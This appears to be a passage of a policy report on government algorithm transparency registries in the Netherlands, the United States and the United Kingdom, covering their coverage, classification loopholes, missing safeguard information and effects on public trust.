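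In the national registry, organisations describe what an algorithm does, where they use it, how it affects residents and what safeguards they have. They also assign each algorithm to a category. Category A is for AI systems that the EU's AI Act defines as high-risk. Category B is for other "impactful" algorithms, such as one that helps decide who gets a benefit or a parking fine. Category C is for any other algorithms that organisations choose to add for openness.

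An impactful algorithm doesn't have to be AI. *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of simple rules for awarding or recovering subsidies. The EU database would not cover such rules, even though they can affect someone's income as much as a neural network can.

Organisations often leave the fields about safeguards empty. Of the 610 entries published by 2 December 2024, only 127 reported a data protection assessment and 15 an assessment of the effect on human rights, according to *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), a study by the Dutch transparency group Open State. Organisations could tick a box to report an assessment, but the registry did not include the assessment itself. An empty box could mean that the organisation had not done the assessment or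 had done it without reporting it.

By July 2025 the data protection authority found a fundamental rights assessment in 5% of entries, about twice the earlier share. A listed assessment is weak evidence of care, because a government-commissioned evaluation found that the depth of these assessments varied greatly, according to DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026).

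Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported in October that entries were still incomplete and that algorithms bought from outside suppliers were a blind spot. A municipality may not know that a product it bought contains an algorithm, or may depend on the supplier to explain it.

Organisations may also leave out details that fraudsters could use to avoid detection, such as the signs of fraud that an algorithm checks for. They may withhold a whole entry if they can justify it. They have good reasons to keep some of these signs secret, but the exception mostly affects fraud detection, the use that led to the benefits scandal. Someone who finds no entry also can't tell whether an agency has withheld one or has no such algorithm.

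### How much is missing

The number of descriptions rose from 1,034 in July 2025 to 1,450 on 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The interior ministry aims to reach 1,600 during 2026. Doing so by the end of December would take about 22 new descriptions a month, close to the pace of last spring.

Over the same period, the number of affiliated organisations grew from 471 to 513, but an organisation can join without publishing anything. By June 2026, Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined but published nothing. Amsterdam, Utrecht, The Hague and Rotterdam together had 185 descriptions, about one in eight of the total. At least half of the 342 municipalities had published something, up from a third in December 2024.

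Whether 1,450 is a lot depends on how many algorithms the Dutch government uses, which nobody knows. The table shows three attempts to measure the gap between the algorithms registered and those in use. The first comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit, the second from Open State, and the third from a 2025 letter by finance minister Heinen and state secretary van Oostenbruggen about the agency that pays childcare benefit.

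| Count | What it measures against | In the registry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Audit, October 2024 | 433 AI systems that central government was using or had tested | About 22 | 5% |
| Open State, December 2024 | An estimated 16,000 impactful algorithms and high-risk AI systems across all of government | 286 | Under 2% |
| Benefits agency, 2025 | 26 impactful algorithms, after the agency had grouped similar ones | At most 5 | At most 19% |

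The Court of Audit's total of 433 systems comes from reports by 70 departments and agencies. It leaves out municipalities and simple algorithms, but includes experiments and office tools, such as software that takes notes in meetings. Few citizens would need a public entry for those. Only 120 of the systems were in regular use. Even if all the registered systems were among those 120, the registry would have covered 18% of them, so the experiments don't explain most of the gap.

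Open State's denominator is much less certain. It multiplied 1,600 public bodies by an average of ten impactful algorithms each, an estimate from the developers of the human rights assessment. They thought a small municipality might have five, a large one 20, and an agency that deals directly with the public 20 to 30. If the true average were five, coverage would double to nearly 4%. (Open State also left 25 registered high-risk systems out of its numerator, but adding them would still give a result below 2%.)

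Some agencies' inventories suggest that ten is too high for many bodies. In *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025), the minister reported that the government's economic forecasting bureau had no algorithms in any of the registry's categories and that the national statistics office had none that it needed to register. The institute that handles claims for mining damage had found six impactful algorithms. However, these bodies classified their own algorithms, and some had not finished looking for them.

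If Open State's figure of 16,000 were right, the register's 1,450 descriptions would cover at most 9% of the total. In December 2024, only about half of the entries described impactful algorithms or high-risk AI. If that is still true, coverage would be below 5%.

The benefits agency's figures are the most informative because the agency itself reported both its total number of impactful algorithms and how many it had published. Years after the scandal, the agency, which pays childcare benefit, had published no more than five of 26. The ministers blamed a shortage of staff and the development of new algorithms. They planned to publish 11 impactful algorithms in 2025 and the rest in 2026.

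The Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions and child benefit, did much better. According to the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, the social affairs ministry, it had published every algorithm it knew of in categories A and B, apparently including two that select people for checks. A large benefits agency can evidently publish all its known algorithms in these categories.

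### What watchdogs and officials say about the registry

In *Algorithm Registers* (2025), Esther Nieuwenhuizen studied the people who fill in Dutch registries and those who are supposed to use them. She interviewed 27 people from public organisations, oversight authorities and outside watchdogs, and analysed 33 policy documents.

Her findings support the main criticisms. Public organisations were selective about what they disclosed, and neither the watchdogs nor the oversight authorities found the registries useful. But she also found signs of a "disciplining effect", in which having to register algorithms may lead an organisation to use them more responsibly. She concluded that registries were not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but were "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the organisations.

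Preparing a register entry could reveal problems to an organisation before any outsider reads the entry. In a presentation, Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) described how staff gather documentation about an algorithm, review it, rewrite it for the public, publish it and keep it up to date until the organisation stops using the algorithm. To do this, someone has to find out what the algorithm does and who is responsible for it, and may discover that nobody in the organisation knows.

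The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) has described something similar. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), its algorithm governance specialist, Kari Spijker, said that registration had forced staff to decide what counted as an algorithm and prompted them to update and expand the ACM's internal list. By August 2025 the authority had identified about 50 algorithms, none of which it classified as high-risk or impactful, and had published two. By February 2026 it had published 15.

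The article is promotional, and the ACM gave no example of an algorithm it had corrected or abandoned. But the agency that runs business subsidies had a similar experience. It had published only four algorithms before it set up a registration task force, which found 38 in use. This is good evidence that registration helps organisations learn which algorithms they have. It is still unclear whether they then treat people more fairly.

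Interviews with 27 people can't settle that question. They help explain how officials prepare entries and why watchdogs ignore them, but not how common those experiences are among some 500 organisations. Officials also have a reason to say that registration made them more careful, since denying it would mean admitting that the work was wasted. A better study would record which algorithms agencies changed or dropped while preparing entries, and compare those changes with changes at similar agencies that did not register.

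The research was also done while the national registry was small. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet were already presenting results in October 2023, and the registry still had fewer than 300 entries at the end of that year, according to Open State. Watchdogs might find a fuller registry more useful, especially if it included more fraud-detection algorithms.

### What a citizen can do with an entry

Open State describes a man, identified by a pseudonym, who thought his municipality had set the taxable value of his flat too high. Other flats of the same size in his building had lower values. He finally reached an official by telephone, who could do nothing for him. A good registry entry would have helped him understand how the municipality calculates values in general, but he needed to know why his own was higher than his neighbours'.

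Most people investigated because of an algorithm would never think to look for its entry in the register. The interior ministry addressed this in a second letter to parliament, on 14 November 2025. It wrote that when an algorithm has led officials to investigate someone for a possible violation, any resulting decision must mention the algorithm's role. It added that the decision should preferably also link to general information about the algorithm, for example in the register.

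Such a link might improve the registry more than another few hundred entries would, because people would see it when they had a reason to read an entry. But agencies warned that they would have to make large changes to their computer systems and procedures. In July 2026 the government was still waiting for the results of a study on algorithms and administrative law before deciding how to inform individuals.

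A citizen who finds the right entry may still need to go to court. Verboeket and van den Brink explain in *Netherlands* (2026) that administrative courts hear challenges to individual decisions, while challenges to the use of an algorithm as such must go to the civil courts. The campaigners against SyRI went to the civil courts and won before either city had opened its registry.

### Floridi against Cath and Jansen

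Floridi praised the city registries when they had only eight entries in total. He thought they would help people see AI as an ordinary public utility, and that cities could easily add entries and copy one another. He also claimed it didn't matter whether anyone checked the registries, because the possibility that someone was watching would be enough to improve officials' choices. He accepted that openness alone might not create trust, and wanted citizens to help design AI services and give feedback with "real teeth".

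Cath and Jansen replied that he was romanticising a voluntary list that left out the most harmful uses of AI, in welfare and policing. They thought political pressures made cities unlikely to add the most sensitive uses. They argued that praising such a limited measure risked becoming "ethics theater", which gives an impression of accountability without providing much. They also objected that governments register a system only after choosing to use it, so registration doesn't address whether they should use AI for that purpose at all.

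Floridi was right that the idea would spread. More than 500 Dutch organisations have now joined the national registry. The disciplining effect also gives some support to his claim about watching, but the ACM's account suggests a different cause. Its staff learned from compiling a list, which they could have done without a public website, though the website may have given them a reason to start. But officials are unlikely to keep worrying about being watched if they learn that watchdogs don't use the registry.

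Cath and Jansen were right about selective disclosure, and the benefits agency's record strongly supports them. But they were too pessimistic about sensitive algorithms. The Social Insurance Bank has published its own, and the government has promised to register the algorithms that central government uses to select people for checks. "Ethics theater" also seems too harsh for a process that helped agencies find algorithms they had overlooked.

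Their objection that registration comes too late still stands, because a description on a website gives residents no say before a system goes into use. Amsterdam reviews systems before use in a separate internal procedure, where the first question is whether the city should want the system at all. A system rejected at that stage would not appear in the registry.

### Should registration be compulsory?

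In July 2025 the data protection authority called for a law requiring government organisations to register their algorithms. It argued that the pioneering phase was over, since the registry had reached 1,000 entries. More than half of municipalities had still registered nothing, and the same was true of more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies, which carry out public tasks outside ministers' direct control.

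The state secretary responsible for digital government, E. van Marum, rejected the idea in September 2025, writing that a legal duty was "not (yet)" appropriate. He noted that the registry had grown from 675 entries in January to 1,000. He preferred to turn the government's guidelines on algorithms into standards that an independent auditor could check. An organisation's leaders would then have to answer for the audit to an elected body, such as a city council. He also asked the central government's audit service to test the registry's quality and completeness.

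Van Marum's plan could improve accuracy more than a duty to register alone, which an agency could satisfy with a few vague sentences. But an auditor who checks only an agency's published entries may never learn about the algorithms it left out. The voluntary approach also has a poor record on coverage. In 2023 the government promised an up-to-date registry by 2025, which, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024), meant registering at least the high-risk algorithms. In December 2024, only 25 of the 610 entries were for high-risk AI systems. By then the 15 ministries had published 22 algorithms between them, and five had published none.

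Parliament has done the most to push the ministries further. Its members passed motions asking them to register impactful algorithms as well as high-risk ones, and ministers had to reply with plans and figures for each agency. The public learned from these replies how little the benefits agency had published. Parliament has acted as what Bovens calls a forum, although it has mostly asked about what is missing from the registry rather than what the entries show.

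The strongest argument against a broad duty is that skilled staff would have to spend time describing many harmless algorithms instead of doing other work, such as replacing old computer systems. A narrower duty would avoid much of this problem. It could cover algorithms that select people for checks or help decide on their benefits, which agencies already have to list to meet the government's targets. It could also require an agency to disclose that it had withheld an entry, even if it kept the contents secret.

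The government has so far relied on voluntary deadlines. In July 2026 it confirmed that central government would register its risk-selection algorithms by the end of the year. Agencies that use personal data for such selection must also say so in their privacy statements by 31 December. A binding rule on human rights assessments may come before one on registration. In December 2025 van Marum told the Senate that his ministry was considering making the assessments more binding for certain types of algorithm, and promised an answer by the end of 2026.

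## The US federal inventory of AI use cases

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI each year, whereas Dutch public bodies publish this information voluntarily. Each agency must send its list to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, and post a public version on its website. The lists for 2025 contain more than 3,600 uses. But agencies decide for themselves which uses are risky, and most entries for the riskiest systems are incomplete.

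### The duty and its exemptions

President Trump first required the inventory in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an OMB memorandum that replaced the Biden administration's rules in April 2025 but kept the inventory. The act requires inventories only through 2027, according to *AI in Small Business Contracting*, a 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. OMB's guidance has no end date, but an administration can withdraw it far more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

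The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. Most research is exempt too, unless its purpose is to build a tool for the agency. The memorandum's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the US inventory would not include the simple rules for awarding subsidies that count as an impactful algorithm in the Netherlands.

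For 20 everyday uses, such as drafting documents, sorting email and unlocking a phone with facial recognition, an agency only has to confirm on a form that it uses AI in that way. This seems sensible, since thousands of entries for word processors would make the important ones hard to find.

An agency may also keep a use out of the public version if disclosure would conflict with the law or government policy. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) forbids withholding an entry to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest.

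### What an entry contains

An ordinary entry gives the system's name, the office that uses it, the problem it is meant to solve, its expected benefits and its outputs. It also gives the system's stage of development, the date it began operating and any outside supplier. The agency must describe the data behind the model and say whether the system uses personal information or demographic variables such as race or age.

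An agency must answer nine more questions about any system that it has fully deployed and judged "high-impact". These ask whether it has:

- tested the system before use
- completed an impact assessment
- identified the possible effects and how it did so
- obtained an independent review
- set up monitoring for harm
- trained the staff who use the system
- built in a fail-safe
- given people a way to appeal
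- consulted users and the public

Seven of the nine questions are multiple choice. A reader can learn that the agency tested a system but not what the test found, and there is no field for error rates or the number of people affected. The "independent" reviewer only has to be someone in the agency who did not help develop the system.

The questions matter because the memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. Few registries have such a rule. Pilot projects are exempt if they are small, temporary and approved by the agency's chief AI officer.

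### Early errors and two growth rates

The first inventories were incomplete and inaccurate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) examined those of 20 large civilian agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five agencies had given comprehensive information for every use. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. GAO told 15 agencies to correct their inventories, but it still found gaps in the next one from the Department of Homeland Security.

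The lists have grown quickly since then, but published growth rates for 2025 differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports an increase of 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. Both give a 2025 total of about 3,611 uses, but they start from different totals for 2024.

The larger figure for the increase is measured from the 1,757 uses in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), which were counted on 17 December 2024, one day after submissions were due. Only 37 agencies, not including the Justice Department, had filed by then. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives the final total as 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The better figure for the increase is 69%, measured from that final total.

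Even 69% probably exaggerates how fast agencies adopted AI. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, and according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an agency spokeswoman said this was mainly because NASA had added research projects to its reporting. Without NASA, the government's total grew by 51%. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the totals for NASA and the Department of Energy had fallen in 2024 because the government had clarified which research counted. The inventory is therefore a better guide to what an agency uses AI for than to how quickly its use is growing.

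### Missing information about high-impact systems

Agencies classified 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had nearly half of them. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact systems lacked some of the required information about safeguards. It counted an answer of "in process" as missing for these systems.

Agencies had to post their inventories by 28 January 2026, about two months before the safeguards became compulsory, so a blank field did not prove that an agency had missed the deadline for the safeguards. But the systems were already in use when the inventories were posted. According to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, the FBI listed nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, and had not finished the required impact assessments.

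Some entries had also become less informative. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had described its protections for patients in more detail in 2024. She thought the department might still be taking the same care, but said she was less confident of that without the detail.

### How systems leave the high-impact class

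In 2024, agencies had to flag a system as affecting rights or safety if it could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The 2025 rules cover a system only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect. Suppose software ranks 500 reported threats and staff have time to investigate only the top 100. The ranking determines which 400 reports nobody investigates, but the agency may say it was not a principal basis for any decision because an official chooses which of the 100 to pursue.

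Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Agencies had put 207 of these in the stricter class in 2024 and kept 175 there in 2025. They downgraded the other 32, including nine Justice Department law enforcement systems, one of which sorts threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies moved eight other systems into the stricter class, including some for medical diagnosis and billing.

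So most of the matched systems kept their classification under the new wording. The number of systems in the stricter class rose from 351 to 445, although their share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Part of that fall is due to NASA's hundreds of research projects, without which the 2025 share would be about 14%.

But the 207 matched systems leave out 144 of the 351 that agencies flagged in 2024. Agencies may have retired, renamed or reclassified these systems, and nobody can easily tell which. A permanent identification number for each use would settle the question. OMB requires one in the private submission but lets agencies delete it from the public version.

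Agencies also apply the definition inconsistently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked systems as not high-impact if their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, which belongs to the same department, marked its systems as high-impact while noting that their output was not the sole basis for action. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one marked it as high-impact.

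The memorandum limits an agency's discretion. It lists uses that officials should presume to be high-impact, such as identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An agency that decides otherwise must document its reasons, and having a human check the output does not automatically exempt a system. Even so, the 2025 inventory contains 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not.

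In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact class, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The distinction between supporting an evaluation and making one may matter little to an applicant whom the software ranks last.

A narrower class has a reasonable purpose, because impact assessments take time and agencies have few people qualified to write them. The older wording, "significantly influence", is also vague. Friedler would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to judge but would cover many more systems. OMB's 2025 guidance still uses the older wording elsewhere, requiring agencies to list a research project if the AI currently controls or significantly influences a decision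 about individuals. OMB could use the same test to decide which entries need information about safeguards, and keep the narrower test for the requirements that take the most work.

### The Small Business Administration's missing inventory

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and advice, published no inventory until 12 March 2026. GAO investigated why.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) began using machine learning in 2021 to detect fraud in its pandemic loan programmes, but from 2021 to 2023 its officials believed it had no AI to report. The officials compiling the list had not asked anyone outside the agency's central technology office. When they did so in 2024, they drew up an internal list of 21 uses. The SBA announced on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but it never did. Officials could not tell the Government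 Accountability Office (GAO) why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left.

The inventory that the SBA finally published gives 2025 operational dates for seven uses, which implies that the systems were running, but officials told GAO that all seven were at an early stage and had no end users yet. The agency had paused its use of AI in March 2025, and officials said the pause was still in effect.

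In 2024, Senator Joni Ernst asked the SBA why it had omitted AI uses that it had publicly acknowledged, according to ExecutiveGov. After the audit, the House Small Business Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require the agency to report to Congress on its AI every year, according to FedScoop. A second bill, U.S. Congress' *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* (2026), would require the agency to follow GAO's recommendation to document who is responsible for the inventory and how to compile it. In September, the agency's inspector general also told it to classify high-impact uses better and set up a board to oversee AI, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

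The SBA's failure to post a list drew a lot of attention for a small user of AI, partly because anyone could check whether it had posted one.

### What the tax service leaves out

Omissions are much harder to spot when an agency does publish a list. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the public and internal inventories of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. In June 2025, the internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses. The IRS classed 65 of them as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research, so the public could see at most 61.

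Some secrecy is reasonable, as it is for Dutch fraud-detection algorithms, but the public inventory does not show how many uses agencies have withheld. OMB asks agencies to mark each use they withhold, so it could publish a total for each agency without revealing anything about the systems. It already requires agencies to publish the number of systems exempted by waivers, even if the systems themselves are secret.

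The internal list was incomplete too. It omitted several tools that criminal investigators use to gather information online. It also omitted the AI that a contractor called ID.me uses to verify taxpayers' identities, which includes biometric identification. Officials responsible for that contract told GAO they had not known that ID.me used AI. Procurement staff had not searched the agency's thousands of other contracts for AI, so the list may have omitted other AI used by contractors.

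GAO found at least one fault in 62 of the entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked basic information about their status, such as whether they were active. One entry covered a model that the IRS had first built to choose tax returns for research audits. Two other units now use it to look for taxpayers who may have broken the rules. GAO thought these uses should have separate entries because the risks may differ. The IRS disagreed, saying the uses have a similar goal.

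The IRS checked entries for quality in 2024 but suspended the reviews in early 2025 because of staff cuts. The team that maintains the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its staff. Officials said they preferred a partial entry to none, so the list can grow while becoming less reliable. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, and its criminal investigators planned to add seven uses to the internal list.

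Outsiders could not have found most of this, because they lacked GAO's access to the internal inventory and its ability to question the officials who ran the systems.

### The April 2026 deadline

The deadline for minimum safeguards was the first real test of whether an inventory entry could lead an agency to stop using a system. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their updated inventories with earlier ones.

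| Agency | What it did | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short | Nothing reported |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard fields for 90 deployed systems and took four others out of deployment | Nothing reported |
| State | Retired one pilot | Information about appeals for two systems |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short | Full monitoring and an independent review for its one high-impact system |
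| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Some safeguards for its one deployed high-impact system |
| Energy | Relabelled two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact | Nothing reported |

The four systems at Veterans Affairs are the best evidence that the rule had an effect, because the change appears in the inventory itself. The evidence is still only moderate, since the department may have withdrawn some of the systems for other reasons. Labor did not say whether it had stopped any systems.

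Once an agency relabels a system as no longer high-impact, the safeguards stop applying to it, just as they would if the agency had switched it off. Some of the new labels may be correct. An office assistant such as Copilot mostly drafts text and summarises documents, so the Energy Department may have been overcautious when it first called it high-impact. But without reading the agency's reasons, an outsider can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding the safeguards.

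An agency can also waive a safeguard if its chief AI officer decides that complying would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Waivers have been rare so far. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had not undergone an independent review. The Energy Department does not classify that tool as high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

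The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had posted no updated inventories when FedScoop checked. Homeland Security's high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days in a budget dispute. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

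Agencies face no fine for missing the deadline, and the memorandum creates no rights for the public. If an agency neither adds the safeguards nor stops using the system, the pressure has to come from OMB, Congress or the press. In the inventory, FedScoop found two tools at the Department of Health and Human Services that search grants and job descriptions for conflicts with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. It could also spot the relabelled systems, but only because the agencies had published earlier versions of their lists.

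## The UK's algorithmic transparency records and the evidence on public trust

UK central government bodies must publish a separate record for each algorithmic tool that affects the public, whereas US agencies add a line to a yearly inventory. The records follow a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which covers how a tool is used in more detail than the US inventory or the EU database. Few records exist so far, and the highest published count is 136. The government expects the records to increase public trust in its use of AI, but no published study seems to have tested this.

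### From a voluntary template to a mandate

In 2020, when the pandemic stopped schools from holding exams, an algorithm estimated students' grades and unfairly favoured those at private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, uses this case to explain why the UK needed a transparency standard, and argues that secrecy made many such controversies worse.

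The UK government published the first version of its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard on 29 November 2021, with support from its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) divides each record into two tiers. Tier 1 is a short, plain-language summary for the general public, and Tier 2 has the details that journalists, researchers and campaign groups might want.

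Hardly anyone filled in the template while it was voluntary. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months. This means there were only about six in the spring of 2024, more than two years after the launch.

The government made the standard compulsory for departments on 6 February 2024, starting with 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. The remaining departments come next, along with "arm's-length bodies" such as the prison and probation service, which do public work with some independence from ministers. These bodies must comply only if they provide public services or routinely deal with the public. Councils and police forces can publish records voluntarily, and a few do.

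### Which tools need a record

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool that interacts directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on decisions about people. A tool can have that influence just by scoring or sorting cases, so the definition is much broader than the US test of whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. Software that only ranked reported threats would need a record in Britain, even if an official made every decision.

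Whether software needs a transparency record depends on how it is used. A department that uses text recognition to digitise old archives doesn't have to publish a record, but one that uses it to read application forms does, because errors in reading some people's handwriting could affect whether their applications succeed.

Models that inform general policy, such as forecasts of demand for a service, are exempt, as is a civil servant's use of Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a meeting. Those exemptions are sensible. A more doubtful one covers software that a public body uses to match records about the same person when cleaning up a database. The government argues that this involves no significant decision, but a wrong match could put one person's debts on another person's file, and an official might later act on them.

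The rules on secrecy draw on the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can ask a public body for documents. Officials publish whatever they would have to release if someone requested the full record. If they leave a field blank, the policy recommends marking it as exempt and giving a reason. A reader who doubts the reason can request the information under the Act, and can complain to the Information Commissioner if the body refuses. This is a better safeguard than most registries offer. It fails only for tools so secret that the body won't confirm they exist, because those have no public record.

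### What a record contains

A body must state whether an outside supplier was involved and, if so, give the supplier's name, company number and role, and the type of procurement. The government warns bodies against citing commercial secrecy too freely to withhold these details. The template doesn't appear to have a field for the tool's cost.

Records must cover a tool's performance, but the public body chooses which figures to give. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for people writing records, suggests measures of accuracy and asks for any tests of bias. Other fields cover how staff use the output, how many decisions the tool affects, how people can appeal, what the body did before and which alternatives it considered. The number of decisions helps a reader judge how much an error rate matters, and neither the US inventory nor the EU database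 includes it.

One published record covers an online service that people on probation use to check in with their probation officer. According to the one-line summary on *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, the UK government's public website for the records, a person submits a video and Amazon's Rekognition software compares their face with a photo on file. Readers can therefore learn the supplier, the task and the people affected from the summary alone.

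The rest of the template covers who is responsible for the tool, how many checks it makes, how staff review the results and what someone can do about a mistake. For a person on probation, the most important figure is probably how often the software fails to recognise the right face, since a failed check might look like a missed appointment. An overall figure could be misleading. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 5.5% of a group that makes up a tenth of users and 0.5% of everyone else. The overall error rate is 1%, so the body could truthfully report 99% accuracy. The guidance encourages bodies to report results for separate groups, but a body can do this only if it has tested each group.

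The guidance gives a better example answer, in which a fictional council uses an algorithm to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. The council compares how often children of different sexes and religions get a school they prefer, and adjusts the model if its measure of parity falls below 0.85. If that measure is the lower success rate divided by the higher one, as it often is, then rates of 80% for girls and 72% for boys would give 0.9, which is acceptable. If the rate for boys were 64%, the result would be 0.8 and the council would adjust the model. A reader could hold the council to that standard, but the template doesn't require real public bodies to set one.

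Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. At five hours each, 136 records would take one person about four months. Collecting the information takes longer, especially when it comes from suppliers, and lawyers, press officers and senior managers may all have to approve the text.

Readers can filter the website by organisation, type of public service, region or stage of use, but not by supplier. Someone who learned of a fault in Rekognition could not filter for all the public bodies that use it.

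### How complete the records are

The number of records rose from 59 in May 2025 to 125 by April 2026, about six new records a month. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an undated but probably later count, found 136 records from 73 public bodies. The science and technology department and the Department for Work and Pensions had the most, six each. The Dutch Algorithm Register has more than ten times as many entries for a much smaller country, although it also accepts simple rule-based algorithms and has hundreds of municipalities as members.

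Ian Murray, the minister for data and digital infrastructure, told Parliament in November 2025 that there were "over 36" records (Murray, 2025, in *Public Sector*), although the official count had been 59 six months earlier. His figure may come from an old partial count, because in May the Government Digital Service had mentioned 26 recent records from central government and ten from councils and devolved administrations, which add up to 36.

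The Government Digital Service reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for "all currently identified in-scope algorithmic tools (as of March 2025)". It says this gives "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. That overstates the achievement, because the claim doesn't cover tools that departments started using after March 2025 or failed to identify. US experience suggests that officials often overlook AI inside products they have bought.

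The claim also leaves out arm's-length bodies, which run many of the services people use, including prisons, probation and land registration. Those that deal with the public still have to publish records, but the government has not claimed that they have finished. Several have published records, including the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which has one for a tool that helps decide which vehicle-testing garages to inspect.

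Nobody can calculate what share of tools the records cover, because no mandatory system counts every AI tool in use across government, as Murray (2026) acknowledged in February in *Government Departments*. Yet when asked in a parliamentary question that month whether the government keeps a register of its AI systems, Murray described the ATRS. Departments have already had to search for tools that meet the criteria, so each could publish how many it found and how many it withheld.

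The records include some sensitive algorithms of the kind that critics of the early Dutch and Finnish city registries expected governments to leave out. One record covers a tool that looks for fraud in advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Another covers tools that assess the risk of reoffending.

### What happens if a body does not publish

The mandate is government policy, not law, and the main pressure to comply is financial. According to Murray, a team that asks for money for a tool covered by the standard must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds.

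This pressure is useful because it comes before the body has bought the tool, when refusing is still easy. But the team only has to promise at that stage, and Murray named no penalty for breaking the promise. The control also does little about tools that a body already owns, unless it needs more money for them. The Government Digital Service could strengthen the control by checking, each time a body asks for new funding, whether it has kept its earlier promises.

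Suppliers could also delay the records. Murray told Parliament that suppliers have to provide enough information for them. The guidance suggests that officials ask their commercial contact for this information and explain why transparency matters. Officials will be in a stronger position if the contract already requires the supplier to help.

Australia has had similar problems with a simpler requirement. Since February 2025, most of its federal agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) summarises an audit led by researchers at the University of Sydney, who found that many statements were hard to locate and some did not meet the required standard. They found no statement for 30 bodies that might be covered, though the responsible agency considered them exempt. The researchers recommended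 a single website for the statements, which the UK already has for its records, and an explicit list of the bodies that must comply. They also wanted the agency to consider consequences for non-compliance.

### Does publication increase trust?

The government has always given trust as one of the main reasons for the standard. Before designing it, officials had some evidence from *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a BritainThinks study for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Participants cared most about information when they thought an algorithm was risky, and in those cases they wanted it before or at the moment they dealt with the algorithm. They expected less information about uses that worried them less.

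The mandate doesn't follow that advice. It requires bodies to publish a record on a central website for every tool it covers, but not to tell the people affected that the record exists.

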